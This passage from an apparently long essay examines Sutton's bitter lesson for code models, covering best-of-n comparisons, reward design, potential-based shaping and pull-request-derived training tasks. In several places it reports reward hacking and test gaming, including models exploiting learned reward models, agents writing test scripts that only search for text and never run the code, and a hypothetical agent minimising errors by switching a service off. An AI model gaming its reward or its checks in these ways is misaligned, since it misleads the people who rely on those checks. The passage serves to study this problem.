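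The techniques that still helped mostly gave the model information it could not work out from the prompt. One looks for smart contracts that let somebody reuse the same digital signature for several payments. It first runs a program analysis to extract the code that affects the signature check. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed bugs and false alarms, was 88, compared with 40 for the prompt. Describing such an analysis to a model does not give it the results, which may be why adding each paper's method to the prompt made little difference overall. The prompt without the method did better for 14 papers, the prompt with it did better for 12, and the results for the other nine were mixed.

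The surviving techniques may also lose their advantage. Salsabil and colleagues expect that a model with tools, or one that could check and revise its work, would close much of the remaining gap. They also argue that better models will make the surviving techniques more effective, but this is a prediction because they did not run any of the 35 techniques on Sonnet 4.6.

### The same model with and without hand-built agents

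The study opens with an example from formal verification, in which a tool checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Verus does this for Rust programs, but programmers usually have to add many proof steps before it accepts their code. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) automated this work with specialised agents, each designed to repair a particular kind of error or improve one part of a proof. Salsabil and colleagues report that AutoVerus solved 20% of the problems in a later benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% with one straightforward prompt.

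Both figures come from *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), which took 849 proof tasks from eight real software projects. Differences in setup complicate the contrast. AutoVerus ran on o4-mini, a weaker OpenAI model. Sonnet 4.5 received only one short prompt, but it worked inside a general coding agent that let it run Verus, read the errors and try again. It ran Verus an average of about ten times per task, and its first attempt was correct on only 3% of tasks.

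The benchmark also includes a fairer comparison, in which each model worked in both a general coding agent and an improved version of AutoVerus. To improve AutoVerus, the researchers interviewed experts who had written proofs for two of the projects, then added about 15,600 lines of Python and more than 16 specialised agents.

| Model | General coding agent | Hand-built proof agents |
|---|---|---|
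| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |

The experts' knowledge more than doubled the weakest model's success rate, but it made the two strongest models worse. This is unusually direct evidence for Sutton's third observation, that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back, because each row compares results from the same model. The general agent improved with each stronger model, reaching 94% with Claude Opus 4.5.

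Yang and colleagues suggest that the hand-built system hurt the stronger models by forcing them to fix one error at a time. On one task, Sonnet 4.5 needed ten steps in that system and found the correct proof only after the 20-minute limit. In the general agent, it wrote a 53-line change and finished in two and a half minutes, on its third try. However, the general agent had no time limit, and Sonnet 4.5 cost $5.61 per task there, compared with $1.47 in the hand-built system. Some of the general agent's advantage may have come from spending nearly four times as much.

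Other human contributions still helped. In 460 of the tasks, the experts had broken the proof into lemmas, or smaller results, and the models could see the lemmas' statements but not their proofs. Without these statements, Sonnet 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 71% to 57%, while that of the stronger model, Opus 4.5, fell only from 92% to 87%. People had also written the specification for every task, averaging 498 lines, so even Opus 4.5 still relied on people to decide what to prove.

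### What else comes with a newer model

Besides using more computation, the developer of a newer model has usually paid for expert answers, practice environments and better training data, as Patel and Millidge described. When Sonnet 4.6 beats a technique built around GPT-4o, part of its advantage may come from human knowledge that Anthropic added during training. The result shows that a general product overtook a specialised one, which is a weaker claim than Sutton's.

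This difference may not matter much to a research group choosing what to work on. The group does not pay to train the new model, and running the simpler version of the prompts in the Virginia study cost an average of $6.50 per paper. A technique that took months to build can become obsolete because someone else spent money, whether on chips or on experts. But a group that needed the best results in 2025 could not have used a 2026 model, so the study does not show that the original work was a mistake at the time.

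The newer model's training data may also have included the test questions. HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, has been public since 2021, and the single prompt beat every technique the study tested on it. Salsabil and colleagues point out that the older models' training data probably included it too, so they cannot say how much this affected the comparison. Their budget of $15 per paper also limited the study, because it covered the full dataset for only 15 papers. For the other 20, they compared a score on a sample with a published score on the whole set.

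Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the other results. OpenAI checked that the 2024 olympiad took place after o3's training data ended. One of the eight Rust projects was not public when Yang and colleagues received its code, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 83% of that project's tasks, slightly more than the model's average. Across the benchmark, Sonnet 4.5's typical proof shared only 6.5% of its lines with the human one.

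### Giving every technique the same number of calls

Testing all the techniques on the same model keeps differences in training from skewing the comparison. Kadam (2026) did this in *Beyond Passing Tests* for published methods of making generated code more readable, faster or more secure. Kadam also controlled how many times each method could call the model, which most of the original papers had not done.

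The number of calls matters because many techniques take a lot of computation. In self-refinement, for example, a model writes a program, criticises it and then revises it, which takes three calls. If a researcher compares the result with a program from a single call, any improvement could come from the criticism or from the extra computation. A fairer comparison uses the same number of calls for best-of-n, which draws n programs independently and keeps the one that a ranker scores highest.

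Best-of-n is a simple form of search, and it can be surprisingly powerful. If each program has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of n independent programs is good is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 30%, the chance that at least one program is good is 76% with four programs and more than 99% with 16. These figures are upper limits on the chance of selecting a good program, because the ranker also has to recognise it. The o1-ioi system had the same difficulty when it wrote gold-medal programs but did not submit them.

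Kadam's ranker first discarded programs that failed the task's public examples. It then ran three static analysers on the rest and ranked programs with fewer findings higher, giving some findings more weight than others. Pylint checks for errors and poor style, Bandit for insecure code and Safety for packages with known vulnerabilities. The ranker had no access to the hidden tests that determined the final scores.

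His main experiment used four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, with budgets of one, four, eight and 16 calls. Whether self-refinement looked effective depended on what it was compared with. At four calls, it produced between 0.92 and 4.08 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than a single attempt, depending on the model, but between 4.16 and 5.36 more than best-of-n with the same number of calls.

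Instructions to write good code did even worse on their own. With one call, they increased the number of maintainability issues on all four models. They seemed to help at four calls only because Kadam used the extra calls to generate more programs and rank them.

Issue counts favour best-of-n, since its ranker selects for low counts. Kadam therefore gave more weight to four measures that the ranker did not use: the complexity of the code, a language model's assessment of it, and two security benchmarks that run tests or attacks. Kadam compared each technique with best-of-n on these four measures across four models, which gave 16 comparisons per technique. Within the margin of error, best-of-n did at least as well as quality instructions, planning, self-refinement, a reviewing agent and retrieval of relevant documents in 13 to 16 comparisons each. Repeated feedback from analysers and further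 training of the model clearly beat best-of-n, but almost entirely on the analysers' issue counts.

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on a single model, Gemma 4 31B. He chose the most cited techniques of each type and recent ones with the largest reported gains. He judged each technique on the main measure of what it was meant to improve. Only one, CodeChain, beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, the range of differences that could plausibly come from the choice of tasks. Another 22 were worse by more than the interval, and the other 43 differed from best-of-n by too little to tell which was better. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two wins like CodeChain's, so its result is weak evidence. By contrast, 51 of the 66 had improved on a single attempt, although Kadam did not require those improvements to exceed the interval.

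The head-to-head comparison is less strictly matched than the main experiment. Best-of-n used an average of 4.19 calls per task, whereas prompting techniques typically used about two and multi-agent systems about eight. Kadam also compared each family of techniques with a version of best-of-n closer to its own number of calls. By simple averages, this raised the number of techniques that improved every target measure from 16 to 19 out of 66, so the difference in calls does not explain the poor results. For the 15 techniques aimed at readability, the main measure was the Pylint score, which the ranker also used to choose programs. The other 51 were evaluated on independent measures of speed or security.

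The 43 close results do not prove that those techniques are useless. On the security benchmark, the typical interval was about six points either way, so a worthwhile improvement could have gone undetected. Gemma 4 31B is a mid-sized model, and most of the tasks were short Python functions, so some techniques may do better in large projects. Kadam matched the number of calls rather than tokens, and did not count the computation used for pretraining.

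This success for best-of-n is compatible with the Virginia study, in which choosing among several candidates was the easiest approach to replace. There, a single answer from a newer model beat an older model with several attempts. In the best-of-n comparison, both sides used the same model, and hardly any published technique clearly beat best-of-n. Both results favour general methods, since the first came from better training and the second from search.

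Search selects only for what its ranker rewards, though. On Gemma 4 31B and its sister model, best-of-n kept reducing maintainability issues as it drew more programs, but its score on the hidden tests of HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, fell. The ranker chose the best program using rules from Pylint and Bandit, which programmers had written by hand. The general method, which few hand-engineered techniques could clearly beat, therefore relied on hand-written criteria too.

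## Specifying what is wanted and specifying how to get it

Kadam's ranker used its rules only to choose which finished programs to keep, not to guide how a model wrote them. This distinction is the main defence of hand-written criteria against the bitter lesson. Sutton warns against building in knowledge of how to solve a problem, whereas a criterion only specifies what counts as a solution. If the defence works, a team can write as many tests and style rules as it likes without repeating the mistake of the early chess programmers.

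Sutton's own work supports the distinction between specifying what is wanted and specifying how to get it. Whether the distinction protects a criterion from the bitter lesson depends on which of the two the criterion specifies, and in software they are easy to confuse.

### Rewarding the win

Sutton made this distinction the year before his essay, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook he wrote with the computer scientist Andrew Barto. Sutton and Barto (2018) advise designers to choose rewards that an agent can maximise only by doing what the designer wants. Designers should use the reward to communicate to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should get +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing for a draw or any position before the end. It should not get a reward for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might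 then learn to capture pieces even when this loses the game.

A reward for type annotations and documentation would lead to the same mistake with the three database programs described earlier. Program C would get the highest reward, even though it searches the wrong column.

In a footnote, Sutton and Barto recommend putting prior knowledge in the agent's initial policy (how it chooses actions before training) or its initial value function (its first estimates of how much reward each situation will lead to). Pretraining gives a code model such an initial policy, because the model learns people's coding habits before it earns any reward. By this standard, developers may teach a model good habits through examples but should not reward it for them. Sutton has since come to doubt that even starting from human knowledge works well.

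The book's examples do not always follow the rule. In one, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. Its owner might want smooth movement for its own sake, or only because jerky movement wears out the motors. In the second case, the penalty specifies how to look after the arm. For many quality criteria for code, it is similarly unclear whether they specify what is wanted or how to get it.

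Even a reward that contains no advice can misstate the goal. In one exercise, a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing at any other time, without reducing the reward for delay. The robot never gets faster, because it earns the same whether it leaves at once or wanders for an hour. The designer wanted speed but forgot to include it in the reward, much as the tests that used only ordinary names left out safety.

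### What a single number can express

The textbook also sets out Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If the hypothesis is true, whatever people want from their software can be expressed as a reward.

This helps the defence less than it might seem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is simply to behave in a certain way, because the designer can give +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other. Such a reward is a complete set of instructions, so putting a rule in the reward does not by itself make it a goal.

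Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
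- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

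The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth. With all five, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest:

u(step, then rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(rest)

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers should not take these conditions for granted. Some philosophers think values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared, which would violate completeness. Independence excludes some common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues also cite proofs that a single reward of this kind cannot capture certain goals with several criteria. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals, though they call Sutton's hypothesis a dogma only loosely, since he offered it as a hypothesis.

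The problem is practical because code quality has several criteria. Suppose a company would never accept even a tiny chance of leaking its customers' passwords in return for more readable code. Its preferences violate continuity, because no gamble between "safe and readable" and "leaking" is exactly as good as "safe but hard to read". A reward that adds up security and readability always implies a rate at which one can be traded for the other. A huge penalty for leaks makes that rate very unfavourable but cannot rule out the trade.

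This is an argument against reducing everything to one number, and it leaves people with more to decide, because somebody has to choose the weights and more computation will not determine what they should be. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals its designer has for it. Code models are in the second situation. The outcomes that matter are those for the people who own and use the software, including a break-in years later that the model will never observe in training.

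### Checking as a separate job

Sutton (2001) had already separated doing a task from checking the result, in a note on how AI systems could maintain their own knowledge. A robot might have a procedure for getting to the lunchroom by going down one floor, but it also needs a verifier, a separate way of finding out whether it has arrived. Similarly, a robot with a visual chair detector depends on people to correct its mistakes unless it can try sitting on things. It can then find out for itself which ones are good for sitting on, and improve its detector.

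The next day, Sutton (2001) turned this into a general principle in *Verification, The Key to AI*, arguing that an AI system can build up its knowledge and keep it accurate only if it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct the errors, and the system cannot grow beyond what they can monitor. Deep Blue only partly met this standard. It checked each move by searching the positions that followed, but it could not assess the function that scored those positions, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon could assess and improve its own scoring function.

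On this account, Deep Blue's rule about rooks was a problem because the machine could not discover when the rule was wrong. The principle gives hand-written criteria only partial support. A code model can run a test to find out whether its program returns the right record. It can also check whether a function stays within a 20-line limit, but that check cannot show whether a longer function would have been easier to change. The limit is like the chair detector in this respect. Having somebody change the code would test the limit, as sitting down tests the detector.

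Sutton warned that verification can be much harder to specify than the knowledge itself. For example, it is easy to write "there is a book on the table" but very complicated to describe the sights and touches that would confirm it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. The two claims are compatible because a check can be hard to write but quick to run. People may need days to write good tests for a problem, but a computer can then apply them to millions of programs. The essay recommends doing this kind of work in advance.

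"Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, solutions are easy to rank, and checking is quick, possible for many solutions at once and closely related to real quality. A limit on function length is quick to check and works on any number of programs, but programmers disagree about it, and its relation to quality is uncertain. The essay seems too optimistic when it suggests that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, because a layperson who sees the pages load can't tell whether the site is open to SQL injection.

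### Judging an action before or after its consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton returned to the question of where rewards should come from, this time with David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They distinguish human prejudgement, which is a person's verdict on an action before anyone knows its consequences, from grounded rewards, which measure those consequences.

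People can supply both prejudgements and grounded rewards. An expert who marks a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, as is a reviewer who reads a program and calls it maintainable. Somebody who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward, and so does a colleague who spends an afternoon changing the program and then reports how it went.

Silver and Sutton claim that relying on prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. For example, a reviewer who dislikes long functions would train a model away from a design that needed one, even if it was the best design available. Silver and Sutton offer no experiment that isolates this effect, and the ceiling may be higher than the phrase suggests, because it depends on how well raters can judge, which may be much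 better than they can perform. A programmer who would never have thought of a clever algorithm can often follow it and see that it is correct.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another hundred million by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People wrote every rule in a proof checker, but those rules do not limit which proofs a system can find, because a formal proof is any argument that obeys them. A hand-written criterion therefore need not limit what a system can achieve, though it does when it is a fallible guess about what will turn out well.

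Tests combine measurement with human prejudgement. Running a program produces a real measurement, and Silver and Sutton count feedback from running code as a step towards learning from experience. But somebody decided beforehand which result to accept. A linter rule is closer to pure prejudgement, because its author wrote it without seeing the program or what happened to it afterwards.

Silver and Sutton think the world offers plenty of grounded signals, including cost, error rates, productivity, efficiency and energy consumption. Developers can measure all of these for software in use. But any one of them alone makes a poor goal: an agent that only minimised errors, for example, could do very well by switching the service off.

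Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals as the lower-level goal. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, then selects and combines signals to suit what the user asked for. If somebody wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction then adjusts which signals the network picks or how it weights them. They hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning in this way.

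For a web service, the lower level might reward fewer crashes and faster responses. If the agent achieved both by removing features, users would complain and the network would start to reward working features too, without anyone having to write a rule about them in advance. Silver and Sutton argue that developers could often correct a bad reward through this kind of trial and error, although they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

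The sketch has some obvious gaps. If an agent can game every available signal, reweighting them will not help much. An agent might also learn to influence the user's feedback without writing better code. And correction only begins once somebody notices a problem. If a program is open to SQL injection, that may be after an attack.

The two-level reward still separates the goal from the method. People supply the goal as satisfaction with results, which is about the least detailed form it could take, and they would still decide which signals to record. Style rules fit naturally into this scheme only as guesses about what will satisfy users later.

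### Means presented as ends

Many quality criteria are guesses of this kind, which is the most serious objection to the defence. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, says that a good reward should encourage code that is correct, secure and maintainable. It then describes rewards based on static analysers' findings, such as type mismatches and style violations. People want secure and maintainable code, but the absence of style violations is at best a sign that they have it.

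The chess example suggests a way to tell the difference. A player will give up a queen to win the game, so keeping the queen is only a means. Similarly, a property of code is only a means if the people who asked for the program would accept one without it, provided they still got everything the property is supposed to bring.

| Criterion | What people hope to get from it | Do they want it for itself? |
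|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Correct behaviour on every input | In part, since each sound test checks a piece of the goal |
| Short running time | Less waiting and lower costs | Nearly, where somebody waits or pays |
| No injection flaws | Data that outsiders cannot read or change | Nearly, since it describes how the program behaves under attack |
| Type annotations | Fewer mistakes and easier reading | No, they predict these benefits |
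| Short functions | Code that is easy to understand and change | No, they predict this benefit |

Tests and style rules are both proxies for what the user wants, but they fail in different ways. A test that `find_user` returns Alice's record when given her name checks something the user wants, but only for one name, so the risk is in the cases the tests leave out. A limit on function length relies on a theory about what makes code easy to change. That theory can be wrong, so code can obey the limit and still be hard to change. Some tests also rely on theories about how code should be written. For example, a test that requires one function to call a particular other function would reject a program that gave the same results in a better way.

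Speed is almost a goal in itself when a customer is waiting for a page to load, but it matters much less for a report that runs overnight. A reward for speed would still push a model to make that report run faster, perhaps by making the code harder to read.

People can specify protection against injection flaws as either an end or a means. An attack test measures the end, by sending a hostile name to the running program and checking that no other user's record comes back. A rule against building queries out of strings is a means to that end. The rule would correctly flag program B, but it might also flag a query assembled entirely from fixed text, which no attacker could influence. Its advantage is that it covers attacks that nobody has written a test for.

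Type annotations and short functions fail the substitution question. If a program never failed and anyone could change it within minutes, few people would pay extra to have it annotated or cut into smaller pieces. The benefit of these properties also depends on who reads the code. Annotations are less useful to a person or an analyser that can easily work out the types without them. A rule that predicts maintainability well today could therefore predict it badly later, like the expert features in chess programs.

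The substitution question can be answered without identifying a final purpose, because it concerns only what the person setting the task would accept in exchange. This meets the objection a defender could raise, that the distinction has no firm basis because everything is a means to something else. People want fast pages to attract customers, and customers to make money, but they can still say what they would accept instead of fast pages. The answers can vary. If a company's contract requires type annotations, supplying them is part of the task, whatever the company's reasons.

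A better reply is that people often cannot measure the desired result in time. Maintainability may take years to show, whereas an analyser returns a score in under a second. This may justify using a predictor, but it abandons the original defence, because whoever writes the rule is now relying on human knowledge of how to produce good software, the kind of knowledge Sutton expects to lose its value.

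### Hints that cancel out

There is one way to reward a means without changing the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to help an agent learn faster.

Careless shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its destination but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short track in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the work of Ng and colleagues. Every move has a reward of −1, and forward moves get a bonus of 3, so a forward move yields 2 and a backward move yields −1. The bicycle gains 1 from every trip forward and back, so it can collect more reward by going back and forth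 forever than by reaching the goal.

The solution is to give each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, that estimates how promising the state is. The agent then gets this hint for each move:

hint = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. On Klassen's track, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discount. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −4. A trip forward and back therefore earns −2, the same as it did without the hints.

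The same thing happens on any route, because each state's potential appears twice with opposite signs. Over three moves, from state 0 to state 3, the discounted hints are:

- first move: γΦ(1) − Φ(0)
- second move: γ²Φ(2) − γΦ(1)
- third move: γ³Φ(3) − γ²Φ(2)

Everything cancels except γ³Φ(3) − Φ(0). If the agent carries on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total is then −Φ(0), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can be sure of preserving the best policy only with hints of this form.

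Even the reward for capturing pieces that Sutton and Barto forbid would be safe as a potential. The program would gain reward for taking a piece, lose it if the opponent took one back, and give back whatever was left at the end of the game. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based rewards have the same effect on learning as using the potential for the agent's initial value estimates, one of the two places where Sutton and Barto recommend putting prior knowledge. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the proof covers agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

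### The share of tests passed as a potential

Suppose a coding agent edits a program several times and then submits it. It earns a reward of 1 if the submitted program passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise. To help it learn, a developer uses the share of tests passed as the potential. The table shows two attempts from the same starting program, with no discount.

| Moment | Share passed, attempt 1 | Hint | Share passed, attempt 2 | Hint |
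|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | | 0.2 | |
| First edit | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Second edit | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Third edit | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Submission | potential set to 0 | −1.0 | potential set to 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |

The hints show the agent which edits helped, but they add up to the same total in both attempts. Attempt 1 earns 0.8 overall and attempt 2 earns −0.2, so the gap between success and failure is still 1.

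The submission row is essential because without it the agent keeps a reward for the share of tests its final program passes, which can change the best policy. Bahrpeyma explains that when a task ends, the final potential must not depend on what the agent did, and designers usually set it to zero. For example, a cautious approach might always pass nine tests out of ten, while a bold one passes all ten 30% of the time and none otherwise. Under the original reward, the cautious approach earns 0 and the bold one 0.3 on average. If the agent keeps the final potential, the cautious approach earns 0.9 and the bold one 0.6, before subtracting the same 0.2 from both, so the agent would learn the approach that never passes every test.

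Some researchers deliberately accept this risk. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that in a task that rewards only success, a final potential of zero gives every failed attempt the same total return. Its method keeps non-zero final potentials and gives up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

Because of that sameness, hints that cancel have no effect when a code model is trained with basic GRPO, which gives each attempt a single score. The hints add the same constant to every score in the group. This changes neither the differences from the mean nor the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Such hints can help only if the training method gives credit to individual steps, and a model that writes its program in one go and submits it has no intermediate steps to learn from.

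Developers who want partial credit with GRPO therefore tend to replace the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed. Bahrpeyma classes this as reward replacement, which the guarantee does not cover. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on three small models in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO, partial credit was ahead early in training, but the two rewards finished almost level, at 40.9% and 40.6% of test problems solved with one attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with partial credit solved fewer, 55.6% against 57.6%. On Qwen3-4B, partial credit did worse on both measures.

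Li and colleagues found that partial credit gave the models more varied feedback, as intended. But the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress. A crude shortcut can pass most tests without being a step toward a correct program, while a nearly correct program with one small mistake may fail almost all of them. So even a signal made entirely of parts of the goal can be a poor measure of how close a program is to meeting all of it.

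*COBALT* (2026) trains models to revise code over several turns. In preliminary studies, models rewarded with the raw share of tests passed learned to keep producing partly correct programs, the behaviour that the cautious approach illustrates. *COBALT* switched to a reward that rises in stages and added a tenth of the change in the share passed, measured against the best earlier program. This addition resembles a potential-based hint, but the terms do not fully cancel. The reward also includes a bonus for longer reasoning and for certain keywords in it, so it plainly depends on how the model solves a problem.

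Some evidence favors partial credit. In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that repeatedly rewrites the prompt given to a code model learned better from the share of tests passed, with penalties for crashes, than from an all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit may have been more useful here because the agent receives a score after each rewrite. Reward shaping can also work in practice without theoretical guarantees. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping that lacks them.

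### A bonus the agent keeps

Quality scores usually enter the reward as a bonus that the agent gets at the end, for the finished program. No later step subtracts this bonus, so it does not cancel.

Even a small bonus of this kind can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy passes the tests 95% of the time and produces code with a quality score of 0.3, while another passes 85% of the time and scores 0.9. The first is better on tests alone. If the developer adds 0.2 times the quality score, the first earns 0.95 + 0.06 = 1.01 and the second earns 0.85 + 0.18 = 1.03. Training now favours the policy with tidier code, even though it fails three times as often. Adding the bonus only when the tests pass would narrowly restore the original order, at 1.007 against 1.003, but a larger bonus would reverse it again.

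The developer could turn the quality score into a potential and subtract the bonus on submission. The best policy would then be the same as with no quality score, and code cleaner than the tests require would earn no extra reward. A developer who wants reinforcement learning to produce cleaner code than that has to let the quality score change the goal, and cannot then defend the bonus as a harmless hint.

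Changing the goal is sometimes right. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, however bad that reward is. If the tests use only ordinary names, the safe program A and the vulnerable program B earn the same original reward, and this kind of shaping can't separate them. Adding an attack test would bring the goal closer to what the user wants. A bonus for short functions would also change the goal, but the user wouldn't mind longer functions if the code were just as easy to change.

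## Tests as a hand-written criterion

Of all the hand-written criteria for code, tests fit Sutton's lesson best. They check behaviour, they leave the method open, and developers can produce them in bulk. A test that `find_user` returns Alice's record will accept a hand-written query, a call to a database library or a search through a list in memory. An attack test will accept any program that protects the other records. Both tests will also accept solutions that their authors never thought of, just as the rules of chess let AlphaZero win with moves that no expert had recommended.

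Masud and colleagues recommend basing the main reward on running the code wherever tests exist, whether the task is to write a program, translate it into another language or repair it. They would use other signals only in support, for instance by counting a preference score only once the code passes. Their advice differs for autocomplete, where the output is often a fragment that can't run by itself. Developers then have to compare the fragment with what a programmer wrote, which penalises good continuations that differ from it.

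### Why DeepSeek chose rules over learned rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that simple rules could train a capable model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this model, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without worked examples of reasoning. Its developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, which is close to Sutton's argument.

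R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The first rewarded correct answers, which a program checked against the known result for mathematics problems and against a set of tests for programming contest problems. The second rewarded putting the reasoning between the right markers. Neither part favoured any particular way of reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches.

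DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for these tasks because its researchers had observed that models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more computation and complicated the system. In this case, the fixed rule let DeepSeek apply more computation, because the model could train against it for longer before the reward became unreliable. The slogan version of the bitter lesson might suggest the opposite choice, since a reward model learns its criteria from data and a test does not.

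DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rules about correctness, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added conversational examples and a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. DeepSeek also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only on general requests. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because training on those preferences for longer risked reward hacking.

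Contest problems probably made the tests look more robust than they are. A model that writes and submits one program has far fewer ways to cheat than an agent that can run commands, open files and use a network.

### From a pull request to a training task

Most software work consists of changing existing code, and there is no exam for this work. The nearest equivalent is the pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. Many pull requests contain both a fix and new tests for it, and link to an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, turned such pull requests from 12 Python projects into tasks for language models.

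Developers then applied the same idea to training. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks from 11 projects. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, raised the number to more than 8,100, partly by generating tests automatically instead of relying on human-written ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, reached 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects.

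Suppose a project contains program C from the earlier example, which searches the email column when given a name. A user reports that `find_user` never finds anybody, and a developer's pull request corrects the column and adds a test that looks up Alice. The method of Chen and colleagues would turn this into a task as follows:

1. A language model splits the pull request into the fix and the tests. If there are no tests, the system discards it.
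2. The system restores the old code, with the wrong column, and adds the new test.
3. An agent installs whatever the project needs and writes a script that runs the test and reports pass or fail. If the existing tests are hard to run, the agent may write its own.
4. The system runs the script twice. It must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, or the agent has to try again.
5. The model in training receives the user's report and the old code, and writes its own fix. The script's verdict is the reward.

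A test that fails before the fix can detect the bug, and its passing afterwards shows that at least one solution exists. Letting the agent retry after a failed check raised the share of pull requests that became working tasks from 82.6% to 94%.

Passing both runs doesn't guarantee that the script is a good test, though. A script that only searched the file for the text `WHERE name` would also fail before the fix and pass after it. It would accept a broken function that contained those words and reject a correct one that used a database library. Chen and colleagues therefore have a model read each script and reject any that never runs the code. Agents take shortcuts when they write tests as well as when they try to pass them. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the tasks, 85.00% of its attempts passed both runs, but only 77.81% did so with a script that ran the code.

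Very little of this requires new human work. Developers wrote the original tests to protect their own projects, and the system reuses them with some extra computation. This removes one of the usual objections to hand-written criteria, that people cannot write enough of them. But the supply of tests is uneven. Chen and colleagues started with 33.3 million pull requests and kept about a million. They removed very large changes and those without tests, and gave priority to those with a linked issue. The resulting tasks favour small, well-tested changes, so a model gets less practice at redesigning a system or at work that developers rarely test.

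The tasks work as training material. Reinforcement learning on them raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages.

### Correct code that fails and wrong code that passes

Tests produce both false positives (wrong solutions that pass) and false negatives (correct solutions that fail). False positives make a model more likely to repeat its mistakes, and false negatives make it less likely to write good code.

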